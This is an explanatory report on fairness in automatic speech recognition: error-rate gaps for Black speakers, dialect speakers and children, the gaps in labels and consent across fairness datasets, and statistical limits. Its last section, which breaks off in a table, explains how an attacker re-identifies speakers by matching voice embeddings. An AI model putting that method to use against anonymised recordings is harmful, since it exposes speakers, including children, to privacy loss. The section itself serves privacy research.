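# Ethical and legal limits on collecting speech recordings from children and ethnic minorities for fairness research

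## Why do speech fairness studies need recordings of children and ethnic minorities?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It produces subtitles and medical dictation, carries out spoken commands on phones and smart speakers, and in some schools scores how well children read aloud. Researchers who study fairness in ASR test whether the software makes about as many errors for one group of speakers as for another. They have to run it on recordings of people from each group, because they cannot tell by inspecting the software, and they need to know something about who is speaking in each recording.

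### How researchers train and test ASR

Developers train an ASR system mainly on recordings that already have transcripts. For each recording, an algorithm compares the system's output with the transcript and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Repeating this over a very large collection of speech fits the system to the voices in that collection. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used family of speech models, on 680,000 hours of recordings. Voices that make up a tiny share of those hours have little influence on the result.

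To test the system, researchers run it on recordings that played no part in training and compare the output with a transcript made by a person. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose a girl says "my sister is at school" and the system outputs "my sisters at school today". It has substituted *sisters* for *sister*, deleted *is* and inserted *today*, which makes three errors over five words, a WER of 0.6, or 60%. Inserted words count as errors but do not increase N, so the rate can exceed 100%, as it does on some recordings of small children.

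Developers often publish a single word error rate (WER) for a whole test set, which can hide much higher error rates for minority speakers. In a test set where 95% of the words come from adults with a mainstream accent, for whom the WER is 5%, and the other 5% come from a minority for whom it is 35%, the average is 6.5%. If the developers halve the majority's rate and do nothing for the minority, the average falls by more than a third, to about 4.1%. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports behind prominent ASR systems from 2021 to 2025 and counted 61 uses of an evaluation dataset. Only 12 involved a dataset with any explicit concern for accent diversity.

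The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's errors separately for each group of speakers. Researchers need audio for this because they have to run each new system on speech, and because old error rates go out of date when a company updates its software. They also need demographic labels stored with the recordings, giving each speaker's age, gender, ethnicity, region or first language. Without labels, they can calculate only an average error rate across all speakers. Metzger and colleagues listed 39 datasets that might have let them compare accents but used only four. Several of the rest had no accent labels, some had no native speakers to compare with, and for others the team was still waiting for access. In *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research*, Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues (2023) surveyed 671 papers on software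 that recognises speakers by voice, and they write that nobody can tell whether a model is biased if the test data is biased.

### Errors by ethnicity and dialect

Much of the later work builds on a comparison of Black and white Americans. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them by snippet length and the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in total.

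Across the five services, the average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 0.45 and 0.23. The practical difference is larger than the averages suggest. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is useless, then 23% of the snippets from Black speakers had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

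Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Vocabulary could not explain it, since 98 to 99% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. The team also ran public language models, which estimate how predictable each next word is, and found the Black speakers' snippets slightly more predictable on average. The gap was just as wide on short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. These results pointed to the acoustic model, the part of an ASR system that links sounds to words.

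The matching did not cover the place, the room or the microphone, and the quality of the recordings of Black speakers varies. Poor audio may therefore explain some of the gap, but the differences between towns suggest that it does not explain all of it. The median error rate was 0.20 in Rochester, close to the Californian sites (0.18 and 0.15), but 0.38 in Princeville. When the team counted features of African American English in 150 snippets, Rochester had the fewest per word and Princeville the most. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few speakers per town, but it fits the idea that the errors came more from the way people spoke than from their ethnicity.

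A smaller study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), held region constant by using recordings from Washington State in which everyone read words from a list in the same carrier phrase. Averaged over four commercial systems, the word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for speakers whom the corpus labels ChicanX (of Mexican descent). IBM's system, however, had the same 21% error rate for white and African American speakers. Each group had four people, and the team ran the systems in 2022, so the figures are older than the paper. The groups were small partly because the whole corpus has only five African American speakers among its 112.

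Newer and larger speech recognition systems have mostly not closed the gap between accents. Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight test sets and compared a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) with whichever accent had the highest error rate. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points, depending on the test set, and shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight. On one set of sentences, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS model than with the system just before it in the series. Comparing against the worst-served accent makes the gaps look large, and the datasets label accent and first language rather than ethnicity, so the results are weak evidence about minorities who grew up speaking English.

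*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. It isolated two regular features of the dialect: the shortening of final consonants, as in *tes'* for *test*, and the omission of *is* or *are*, as in *she happy*. Omitting the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while shortening a consonant mainly caused errors in the word it belonged to. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. These results complicate the earlier conclusion that grammar is not to blame. The study had no white comparison group, so it cannot show how large the racial gap is now.

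Researchers also cannot infer one group's errors from another's. In Dutch, Feng, Halpern, Kudina and Scharenborg (2024) measured gaps by gender, age, regional accent and non-native accent. Mojarad and Tang cite the same team's finding that pronunciation differences explain only a fraction of the bias in Dutch and Mandarin, and that remedies have to suit the language and the type of system. Gender gaps among dialect speakers also vary between studies. Koenecke and colleagues found a higher word error rate for Black men than for Black women (0.41 against 0.30), whereas *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of users' experience, describes tests in which women who spoke minority dialects had the worst results. A test set with only one label per speaker would miss both patterns.

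### Errors by age

For children, the gap depends heavily on age. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Balaji Shankar and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on three collections of American children's speech. *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* (2025) gives results by age for a system not trained on children's speech. The most recent figures come from DrivenData's prize competition *On Top of Pasketti* (2026), where the best entries more than halved the error rate of the strongest earlier model for children's speech.

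| Study | System | WER by age |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Whisper large, as released | 43.9% at 4–7; 13.4% at 8–10; 18.6% at 11–15 |
| Ying and colleagues | OWSM, after further training on children | 9.0% at 4–7; 7.3% at 8–10; 1.8% at 11–15 |
| *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* | Baseline with no training on children | 27.4% at 4–6; 8.4% at 7–9; 7.1% at 10–13 |
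| DrivenData | pasketti-word, the competition's open model | 31% at 3–4; 11% at 5–7; 10% at 8–11; 5% at 12 and over |

The rows come from different recordings, so only the trend within each row is meaningful, and even that needs careful interpretation. In Ying and colleagues' data, the children aged 8 to 10 mostly talk with a virtual science tutor, while many recordings of the other ages contain single words or strings of digits. The team could not explain why Whisper did worse at ages 11–15 than at 8–10, because OpenAI has not disclosed Whisper's training data.

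The recording setting affects error rates as much as age does. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a collection on which a Whisper-based method had a word error rate of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5. In recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the word error rate for children ranged from 21% to 111% and was higher for younger children. For Dutch children, *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) cites rates between 9.4% and 43% for Whisper models without extra training, all on a single corpus.

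Speech systems fitted to adults can misrecognise children partly because children have shorter vocal tracts. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end. The lowest resonance of such a tube is c/4L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. With c at 350 metres per second, an adult tract of 17.5 cm resonates at about 500 Hz and a small child's of 12 cm at about 730 Hz. Vowels differ by their resonances, so the system can mistake a child's vowel for a different one. Young children also speak at an uneven pace and pronounce the same word differently each time. Hansen, Dutta and Grand (2025), in *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation*, note that speech sounds and sentence structure change rapidly until about 7 or 8, and they sort children into four age stages: 1–3, 3–5,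 5–8 and over 8. If a dataset labels speakers only as "child", its average results can therefore hide differences between these stages.

The rest of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Hansen and colleagues compare the roughly 230 transcribed hours of MyST, the largest collection of American children's speech they knew of, with adult collections of about 30,000 hours or more. Training on more children's speech greatly reduces errors. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading-screening system, reports error rates of 14% to 38% on MyST for seven models in their released form, and the best fell to 8.8% after further training on children's speech. Researchers therefore need the recordings to reduce the gap in accuracy as well as to measure it.

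### What poor recognition costs

SciPy's *Horton hears a word* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk by DrivenData's Katie Wetstone, lists the consequences for children: reading assessments give wrong scores, speech therapy tools become unreliable, and developers cannot build some classroom tools. Stanford researchers who tested AI models for speech therapy found biases by gender, age and language. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes harms to adults but does not count the people harmed. Its examples include automated English tests whose scores vary with the test taker's first language, dictation software that garbles medical records when doctors are not native speakers, and voice-activated emergency systems that fail on accented or distressed voices.

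According to *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), the best model for a reading application in Bamako, Mali, had a word error rate (WER) of 0.29 for readers under 10. Further training had lowered the rate from 0.56, but it was still well above the rate for older children. The application proved acceptable for teaching in trials at several schools, but every reader who took part was 10 or older, so the trials left out the children for whom it works worst. This is evidence that the application serves younger children less well, but not that any child was harmed.

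ASR errors can also harm a speaker's sense of belonging. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), whom Mojarad and Tang cite, reported that these errors left African Americans feeling "othered" and led them to change how they spoke so that the software would recognise them.

### Why the label is a problem in itself

To show that a system works worse for Black children than for white children, researchers have to record both groups and label each child's race. Those labels make unfair treatment visible, but someone could also use them to discriminate against the child. Removing names offers limited protection, because a voice can itself identify the speaker. But Wetstone attributes the poor performance of ASR for children to the sensitivity of the data, which makes recordings hard to collect and share.

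The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the European Union since 2018, governs how organisations may use personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A voice recording stored with a name or a traceable code is personal data. The GDPR forbids the use of special category data, which include ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Age is not special category data, but the regulation gives children specific protection in other ways.

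A university's research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines a study on people before it starts and can demand changes or refuse it. Hansen and colleagues warn that approval is mandatory for recording children and can take months, and that investigators have to explain where they will store the recordings, how they will use them and how they will protect the child's privacy. They also list the labels that a collection of children's speech would carry: age, ethnicity, race, gender, languages spoken, known developmental delays, socio-economic status and the parents' education. A fairness study could use all of them. Under the GDPR, ethnicity, race and developmental delays fall into the special categories of personal data.

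## What do existing speech datasets leave out, and what can they not measure?

Comparing Black and white children requires both an age label and an ethnicity label for each speaker, and very few speech recordings have both. Of the nine datasets in the table below, only FairLENS includes speakers under 18 and ethnicity labels for more than one group. A maker of police body cameras collected it, and its creators have not announced a public release. The other eight have no children, no ethnicity labels, or ethnicity labels only for adults.

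### The main datasets

The speaker maker Sonos and Meta have each published a dataset for fairness tests. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes 170,413 recordings, about 166 hours, of people in the United States reading music commands aloud, such as "play the song Abbey Road". People who read from a script pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce names they do not know. Meta's Fair-Speech has only 26,471 recordings. Its participants instead answered prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*).

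Meta's older Casual Conversations dataset contains videos of thousands of people talking, with labels for age, gender and skin tone. Another team later transcribed the speech so that researchers could test speech recognition on it.

Volunteers record sentences for Mozilla's Common Voice through a website. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) count 98,579 speakers in the English part of version 23.0. The Artie Bias Corpus consists of 1,712 Common Voice clips that its creators checked by hand.

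Linguists made two of the collections. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains the interviews with Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues used. JASMIN-CGN extends a Dutch collection with speech from children, older people and non-native speakers, some of it recorded while they talked to machines.

*FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024), from the body-camera company Axon Enterprise, describes more than 300 hours of police-related speech, in which participants read officers' reports aloud or described a car accident as if to an officer. The OK Aura dataset, from the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, contains recordings of the phrase that wakes the company's voice assistant and of similar phrases that should not. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether the assistant responds equally well to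 different speakers.

A dash in the table means that the studies cited in this section do not give the detail.

| Dataset | Lowest age | Ethnicity label | Speakers | Consent | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonos Voice Control | 9 | Self-declared, for 98 adults only | 1,038 | Explicit, covering redistribution; children recruited through parents | Academic and research use |
| Fair-Speech | 18 | Self-declared, seven groups | 593 | Explicit, covering recordings and labels | Limited; users may not build models that predict the labels |
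| Casual Conversations | Almost nobody under 18 | None; skin tone instead | Thousands | — | — |
| Common Voice (English) | Ten-year bands, blank for 36% of speakers | None; accent instead | 98,579 | Volunteers | CC0 (free for any use) |
| Artie Bias Corpus | No children | None; accent instead, missing for about 33% of the data | — | Volunteers, through Common Voice | CC0 |
| CORAAL | — | All speakers are African American | Dozens | — | — |
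| JASMIN-CGN | Includes children | None; native or non-native speaker instead | — | — | — |
| FairLENS | "Teen" band (18 and under), no lower limit given | Self-declared, four groups | Over 2,300 | Not described | Not described |
| OK Aura | Band of 0–20 | None; accent instead | 546 | Informed consent | Proprietary; part released for a competition |

Common Voice and Artie, the two datasets that anyone may reuse for any purpose, have no ethnicity labels. Sonos and Fair-Speech have these labels but restrict how the recordings may be used. CORAAL has only Black speakers, so researchers who want to measure a racial gap must get recordings of white speakers from another source, as Koenecke and colleagues did with interviews from California.

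FairLENS gives some idea of what the other datasets miss. Wang and colleagues ran 12 ASR systems on it and found notably higher error rates for Asian, African American, teenage and Southern-accented speakers, and for combinations of these groups. When they moved scripted dialogues from a quiet room to a noisy street, accuracy fell more for pairs of teenagers than for most other pairs. But the teenage group has no stated lower age limit, so the results cannot show whether the systems make more errors for 13-year-olds than for 18-year-olds.

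### The reasons that designers give

Dataset designers usually explain why they excluded a small group, but few explain why they recorded no children. Veliche and colleagues excluded people over 65 because that age group had "too few speakers and utterances", and non-binary speakers "to not show skewed results". They give no reason for not recording anyone under 18.

According to Meta's download page, *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, the dataset also excludes speakers in Illinois, Washington and Texas. Meta gives no reason for this either, and does not mention that all three states have laws on biometric identifiers.

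Fair-Speech leaves out the people for whom a test by age would be most useful. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that children and older people are the two age groups whose voices give a phonetic reason to expect different error rates. Fair-Speech divides people between 18 and 65 into four bands, although voices change little in middle age.

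Herron and colleagues would like data from more speakers, with better labels, but they call collecting it "both expensive and ethically fraught". As examples, they cite the Artie Bias Corpus, whose creators deliberately avoided data from children, and France's 1978 data protection law, which restricts data on ethnic origin.

FairLENS covers four racial groups, which Wang and colleagues chose because together they make up about 95% of the US population. The dataset leaves out Native Americans, who account for 105 of the 593 speakers in Fair-Speech. It also includes only native English speakers. The team gives no reason but hopes to add non-native speakers later.

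López and colleagues do not say why OK Aura has no ethnicity label. They tried to reduce bias through training instead of collecting more speech from under-represented groups, citing the cost of collection and the barriers of "privacy and limited access".

JASMIN-CGN shows that speech datasets can include children. Feng, Halpern, Kudina and Scharenborg used it to measure bias in Dutch ASR, comparing children with adults and native with non-native speakers. Herron and colleagues report that the study found the gap between Dutch speakers from Flanders and from the Netherlands was widest among children and teenagers, and the gender gap was least significant among children. They also caution that some of the study's conclusions rest on small numbers of speakers. Still, the pattern suggests that gaps measured among adults are a poor guide to gaps among children.

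### How Sonos came to have no ethnicity labels for children

Sonos hired a data collection company to recruit at least a set number of speakers for each of 80 combinations of two genders, five age bands (9–16, 17–28, 29–41, 42–54 and 55–100) and eight regional groups. Six of the regional groups are native speakers from different parts of the United States. The other two, which Sonos calls Asian and LatinX, are people living in the United States whose first language is an Asian language or Spanish.

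The finished dataset has 1,038 speakers, 328 of them aged 9 to 16. The company recruited children through their parents, who helped them make the recordings and received the payment. Its privacy policy requires the agreement of someone with parental responsibility before the data of anyone under 16 is processed. Children recorded 96 commands each on average, compared with 193 for most other speakers. Sekkat and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hiring people in these groups.

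Sonos recruited speakers for its dataset in ethnically diverse cities but did not initially label their ethnicity, so, as the team acknowledges, nobody could use the dataset to measure bias between racial groups. Sonos then ran a second campaign to recruit African American and Caucasian speakers and added 98 of them, all adults, to the test portion. The team had relaxed its requirements for the youngest age band because "recruiting children under 16 proved difficult".

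In the text of their paper, Sekkat and colleagues count 50 Caucasian and 48 African American speakers. Their breakdown of the same 98 people by age and region reverses the two numbers. The mistake hardly affects the results, but readers can't tell from the paper which count is right.

In an appendix giving background on the missing labels, the team writes that race and ethnicity are hard to define, and that working with an outside company brings "constraints on what can be asked or assumed of participants", which it does not specify. For these reasons, participants declared their own ethnicity, an approach the contractor agreed to. The team also says that the collection complied fully with the GDPR, but does not attribute the missing labels to any law.

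### What Sonos found

Sekkat and colleagues counted a command as successful only if the system identified both the requested action and every detail, such as the artist's name. They used this measure instead of word error rate because a voice assistant can misrecognise a small word and still play the right song. They further trained an openly available speech model on recordings from 192 people in the Sonos dataset and added a second model to interpret the transcripts. Together, the two models handled 89% of the test commands correctly.

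The team reports the gaps between groups as odds ratios. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a group for which 90% of commands succeed has odds of 9. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups did not differ.

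| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 9–16 | Ages 17–28 | 0.85 | 0.00000004 |
| Ages 29–41 | Ages 17–28 | 1.11 | below 0.0001 |
| Ages 42–54 | Ages 17–28 | 1.48 | below 0.0001 |
| Ages 55–100 | Ages 17–28 | 1.70 | below 0.0001 |
| Six native US regions | Asian group | about 3 | below 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| LatinX group | Asian group | 1.15 | not given |
| Caucasian | African American | 1.59 | 0.000055 |

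An odds ratio of 1.59 would result if 90% of commands from Caucasian speakers and 85% of those from African American speakers succeeded. The gap between native speakers and the Asian group is much larger. If 75% of the Asian group's commands succeeded, an odds ratio of 3 would mean that 90% of the native groups' commands did.

The children's result is harder to interpret. Children did worse overall, but on simple commands such as "play louder", their difference from young adults was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). So the difficulty lay mainly in requests that name songs, albums and artists. Some children may have stumbled over unfamiliar names in the script, in which case the test partly measured their reading.

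The system worked slightly better for men than for women (odds ratio 1.05), but the difference disappeared once the team accounted for region (p = 0.8). The Asian group, for which the system worked worst, has a higher share of women.

Researchers can only correct for speaker characteristics that a dataset labels, as Fair-Speech shows. On this dataset, the error rate of OpenAI's large Whisper model was about twice as high for men as for women (7.9% against 3.9%). Veliche and colleagues related the gender gap to a theory that women tend to speak in a more standard way. But the model also did much worse on Black speakers, and many more of their recordings come from men than from women. When Herron and colleagues tested three models on the same data and compared only speakers who matched on every other label, the gender difference was no longer significant, but the difference between Black and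 white speakers remained.

Herron and colleagues needed ethnicity labels to discover this imbalance. In the Sonos data, 940 of the 1,038 speakers have no ethnicity label, so a similar imbalance could distort the results for age or region without anyone being able to detect it.

### How much 98 speakers can show

The p-value for ethnicity in the Sonos data is too small because Sekkat and colleagues treated every recording as independent. If the system performs poorly on one command from a speaker, it will probably perform poorly on that speaker's next command. The team mentions this assumption and argues that modelling differences between speakers would complicate the method "without bringing massive improvements". For the ethnicity result, however, such modelling could change the conclusion.

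Statisticians correct for this similarity with the design effect, the factor by which it inflates the uncertainty:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of recordings per speaker and ρ is the within-speaker correlation. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one of a person's commands failed tells you nothing about the others, and 1 if a person's commands all succeed or all fail together. The 98 speakers made 14,626 recordings, so m is about 149. Sekkat and colleagues do not report ρ, so suppose for illustration that it is 0.05. At a success rate of 89%, this means that speakers' individual success rates typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. Then:

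design effect = 1 + 148 × 0.05 ≈ 8.4

effective sample = 14,626 / 8.4 ≈ 1,740

The 14,626 recordings then carry about as much information as 1,740 independent ones. The reported p-value of 0.000055 corresponds to a gap about 4.03 standard errors from zero. The standard error grows by a factor of 2.9, the square root of the design effect, so the gap shrinks to 4.03 / 2.9 ≈ 1.39 standard errors. That gives a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

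The odds ratio is 1.59 with or without the correction. If the recordings were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.0. With the correction, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.1, which includes both no gap and a very large one.

The result is significant only if ρ is below roughly 0.02. At a ρ of 0.01, the p-value would be about 0.01. The true value of ρ is probably not zero, because Sekkat and colleagues observed that the system understood some individuals much less well than others in the same group. They also ran a one-way analysis of variance, which found significant differences by age and region but not by ethnicity.

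More recordings from the same 98 speakers would hardly make the estimate more precise. With ρ at 0.05, they could never provide more information than 98 / 0.05 = 1,960 independent recordings, and they already provide the equivalent of 1,740. A much more precise estimate would require more speakers.

After the same correction, the gap between native speakers and the Asian group would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between children and young adults would be close to the significance threshold.

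The evidence still suggests that ASR works less well for Black adults than for white adults. Koenecke and colleagues found a large gap, and so did Veliche and colleagues, who used a statistical model that allows for differences between speakers. In Fair-Speech, which has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, they estimated that the error rate for white speakers was about half that for Black speakers (a ratio of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.57). The size of the gap is uncertain, since the same system's raw error rates were much closer, at 4.0% and 4.9%. Herron and colleagues' reanalysis found a gap in the same direction, with all three models performing worst on Black native speakers of English.

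### Groups that are missing or too small

Researchers cannot study Black children with the Sonos data. The 328 children probably include some, given where Sonos recruited, but none of them has an ethnicity label. The closest substitutes are the children in the Asian and LatinX groups, but the test portion has only about 12 Asian and 16 LatinX children. These estimates come from dividing each group's recordings (about 1,100 to 1,200 for Asian children and 1,500 to 1,600 for LatinX children) by 96 recordings per child.

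Membership in both groups also depends on first language and home country. An American child of Mexican descent who grew up speaking English would count as a native speaker from a region such as the West, and the labels would not record the child's background. The Asian group combines speakers from South and East Asia. Sekkat and colleagues write that "Indian English should probably have been separated from the other Asian groups", and say they lacked the time and money to divide the group further.

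The Sonos data include no children under 9. The team does not explain this limit, but every speaker had to read from a script, and the team mentions younger children who cannot yet read as a subject for future work. In the figures by age in the previous section, error rates are highest among the youngest children, so the Sonos data leave out the ages at which ASR works worst.

The scripts also hide differences in how people phrase things. Someone who reads the Sonos script faithfully will never leave out *is* or *are*, the feature of African American English that Mojarad and Tang tested. Sekkat and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed script removes each group's vocabulary and grammar, but argue that people ask for music in only a few ways and that reading was the only practical way to collect so many recordings. This is a fair defence for a music player, but the results are weak evidence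 of how well ASR handles conversation in a classroom or clinic.

Researchers who want to study combinations of groups need many more speakers than Sonos or Fair-Speech has. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number per group:

n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap in word error rate that the researchers want to detect, and σ is the typical difference between speakers within a group. The two constants set the risks the researchers will accept of reporting a gap that does not exist and of missing one that does. With a gap of 0.10, a σ of 0.15 and the usual constants of 1.96 and 0.84, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 35 speakers per group. To detect a gap half as large, they would need four times as many, about 141.

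The 80 combinations in the Sonos plan would require 2,800 people at 35 speakers each. Sonos has 1,038, an average of 13 per combination. Fair-Speech has 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, so both groups fall below 35 even before they are divided by age or gender.

Tests on such small groups can produce strange results. Herron and colleagues searched for the combination of labels with the highest error rate for Whisper and found a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Whisper handled Native Hawaiian speakers as a whole much better than Black speakers. They warn that a large gap can look significant with only a few speakers, so such a result may reflect a few unusual voices.

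Some researchers use several datasets in one study. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) takes region and age labels from Sonos, and ethnicity and socio-economic background labels from Fair-Speech. This covers more groups, but it cannot show what happens when a speaker is both a child and Black, because no speaker in either dataset has both labels.

### How age bands hide children

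Researchers who reuse these datasets sometimes merge age bands, so their results no longer show children separately. Olijslager and colleagues studied how much speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that recordings of the same person get similar lists, reveal about a speaker's age, gender and accent. They mainly used Common Voice, sorting speakers into Young, Adult and Senior, and then checked their results on Sonos. To make the two datasets comparable, they put everyone in Sonos aged 9 to 28 into "Young".

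The Sonos dataset paper justifies its broad age bands by observing that listeners often cannot tell a speaker in their thirties from one in their forties. That is reasonable for middle-aged adults but not for the "Young" band, which runs from 9 to 28. Wang and colleagues, who set the boundary for teenagers in FairLENS at 18, cite evidence that vocal pitch falls rapidly until adulthood and then stays almost steady. The "Young" band mixes voices from before and after that change. Children made only 38% of the recordings in that band of the Sonos test data, so a figure for "Young" speakers mostly describes young adults.

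Researchers can also merge age bands carefully. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) combined the Sonos bands from 17 to 54 into a single adult group, because voices change little over those years, and kept ages 9 to 16 separate. They removed speakers aged 55 to 100 because that group may be too varied. Across the six models they tested, a simple classifier's accuracy in identifying individual speech sounds differed by 2.7 to 4.2% between children and adults.

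That comparison still covers only some children. The team left out non-native speakers when it compared ages, to keep differences in language background from distorting the result. It also left out children when it compared native with non-native speakers, so it acknowledges that it cannot measure how age and language background combine in non-native children.

OK Aura has an age band from 0 to 20, which could include both toddlers and university students, but the test portion has no speakers in that band and only one over 50. López and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 20 test recordings, which left only the bands from 21 to 50. They report that their best training method reduced the gap between age groups by 84%. This figure doesn't cover children or older people, and the scores they list for each age group imply a smaller reduction, of about 60%. They advise caution because the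 test portion has only 47 speakers.

### Missing and unreliable labels

Even a very large dataset can shrink substantially once researchers need demographic labels. Of the 98,579 English speakers in Common Voice, 36% gave no age. For 39%, the gender was missing or was one that Olijslager and colleagues excluded, such as non-binary. The team also dropped speakers with accents outside its five categories and those with fewer than two recordings. That left 11,209 speakers (about 11%), of whom 80% were men.

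Artie has similar weaknesses. According to Sekkat and colleagues, most of its speakers are young, male and American, and it is too small for strong statistical tests.

The labels that volunteers do provide may also be wrong. *MedVoiceBias* (2025), a study of whether AI models give different medical advice depending on the patient's voice, compared the stated age and gender in 200 Common Voice profiles with how the speakers sounded. The two disagreed in 23% of cases, 18% over age and 5% over gender. Some of those speakers may have entered false details, but others may sound older or younger than they are, so 23% is not an error rate for the labels. The study kept only speakers whose age and gender listeners found obvious, which left 12. This made the labels more reliable but removed everyone whose voice does not match expectations, whom a fairness test ought to include.

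Finding out which labels a dataset has often takes researchers a lot of work. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets, including Common Voice. Eight of the nine gave the speakers' gender, but only two gave accent, one gave age and one gave nationality. They had to search websites, papers and files inside the datasets to find these details. One interviewee had worked with a popular dataset for a while before noticing, by listening to it, that all the voices were North American, although the accompanying paper mentioned this.

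The documentation often includes just as little about consent. The Reid and Williams preprint describes how each of the nine datasets was compiled. VoxCeleb's creators took speech from YouTube videos without the speakers' consent. LibriSpeech, a standard test set for ASR, uses audiobooks whose volunteer readers had agreed to record a book but not to appear in a dataset. For the TED-LIUM collection of conference talks, Reid and Williams could not establish whether the speakers had consented.

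Their checklist for judging the documentation covers speakers' accent, nationality, age, gender, occupation, language background and education, but not their ethnicity.

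## Can a speaker be re-identified from a recording, and does altering the voice prevent it?

An attacker can identify the speaker in an unnamed recording by comparing the voice with recordings of known people, picking up personal details from the words, or using the labels that come with the file. Altering the voice makes the comparison harder, but the protection depends on the attacker's software and on how much speech the dataset holds from each person. Altering the voice also changes some of the sounds that a fairness study sets out to test.

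### How an attacker matches voices

Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated such an attack from start to finish. They imagined someone who receives a dataset of nameless recordings and has also gathered recordings of named people, for example from YouTube. The attacker tries to match as many nameless speakers as possible:

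1. A neural network that has learned to tell speakers apart turns every recording into a speaker embedding, here a list of 192 numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person.
2. The software scores the similarity between each nameless embedding and each named one.
3. The attacker accepts a pair as a match if its score is above a threshold.

One common score is cosine similarity. Once each list is scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. An unnamed recording at (0.8, 0.6) and a recording of Anna at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The unnamed recording and a recording of Ben at (0.8, −0.6) score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker concludes that the unnamed speaker is Anna.

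A low threshold for declaring two recordings a match finds more true matches but also wrongly matches more recordings of different people. An attacker with millions of pairs to compare will prefer a high threshold, since a long list of mostly wrong names is useless. Wiepert and colleagues therefore weighted the rate of false matches about 100,000 times as heavily as the rate of missed ones. They also replaced cosine similarity with a statistical model that accounts for how much one person's recordings normally vary.

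### How often a match is right

For their main test, Wiepert and colleagues used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. They varied the named set from 1,000 to 7,205 people and the nameless set from 150 to 1,000, with only five people in both. The number of comparisons is the product of the two set sizes. On average, the software correctly matched about two of the five people regardless of set size, but the average number of false matches rose from 0.04 to 2.84 as the sets grew.

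Precision is the share of accepted matches that are right. If r is the number of false matches for every true one, then:

precision = 1 / (1 + r)

| Comparisons | False matches per true match | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
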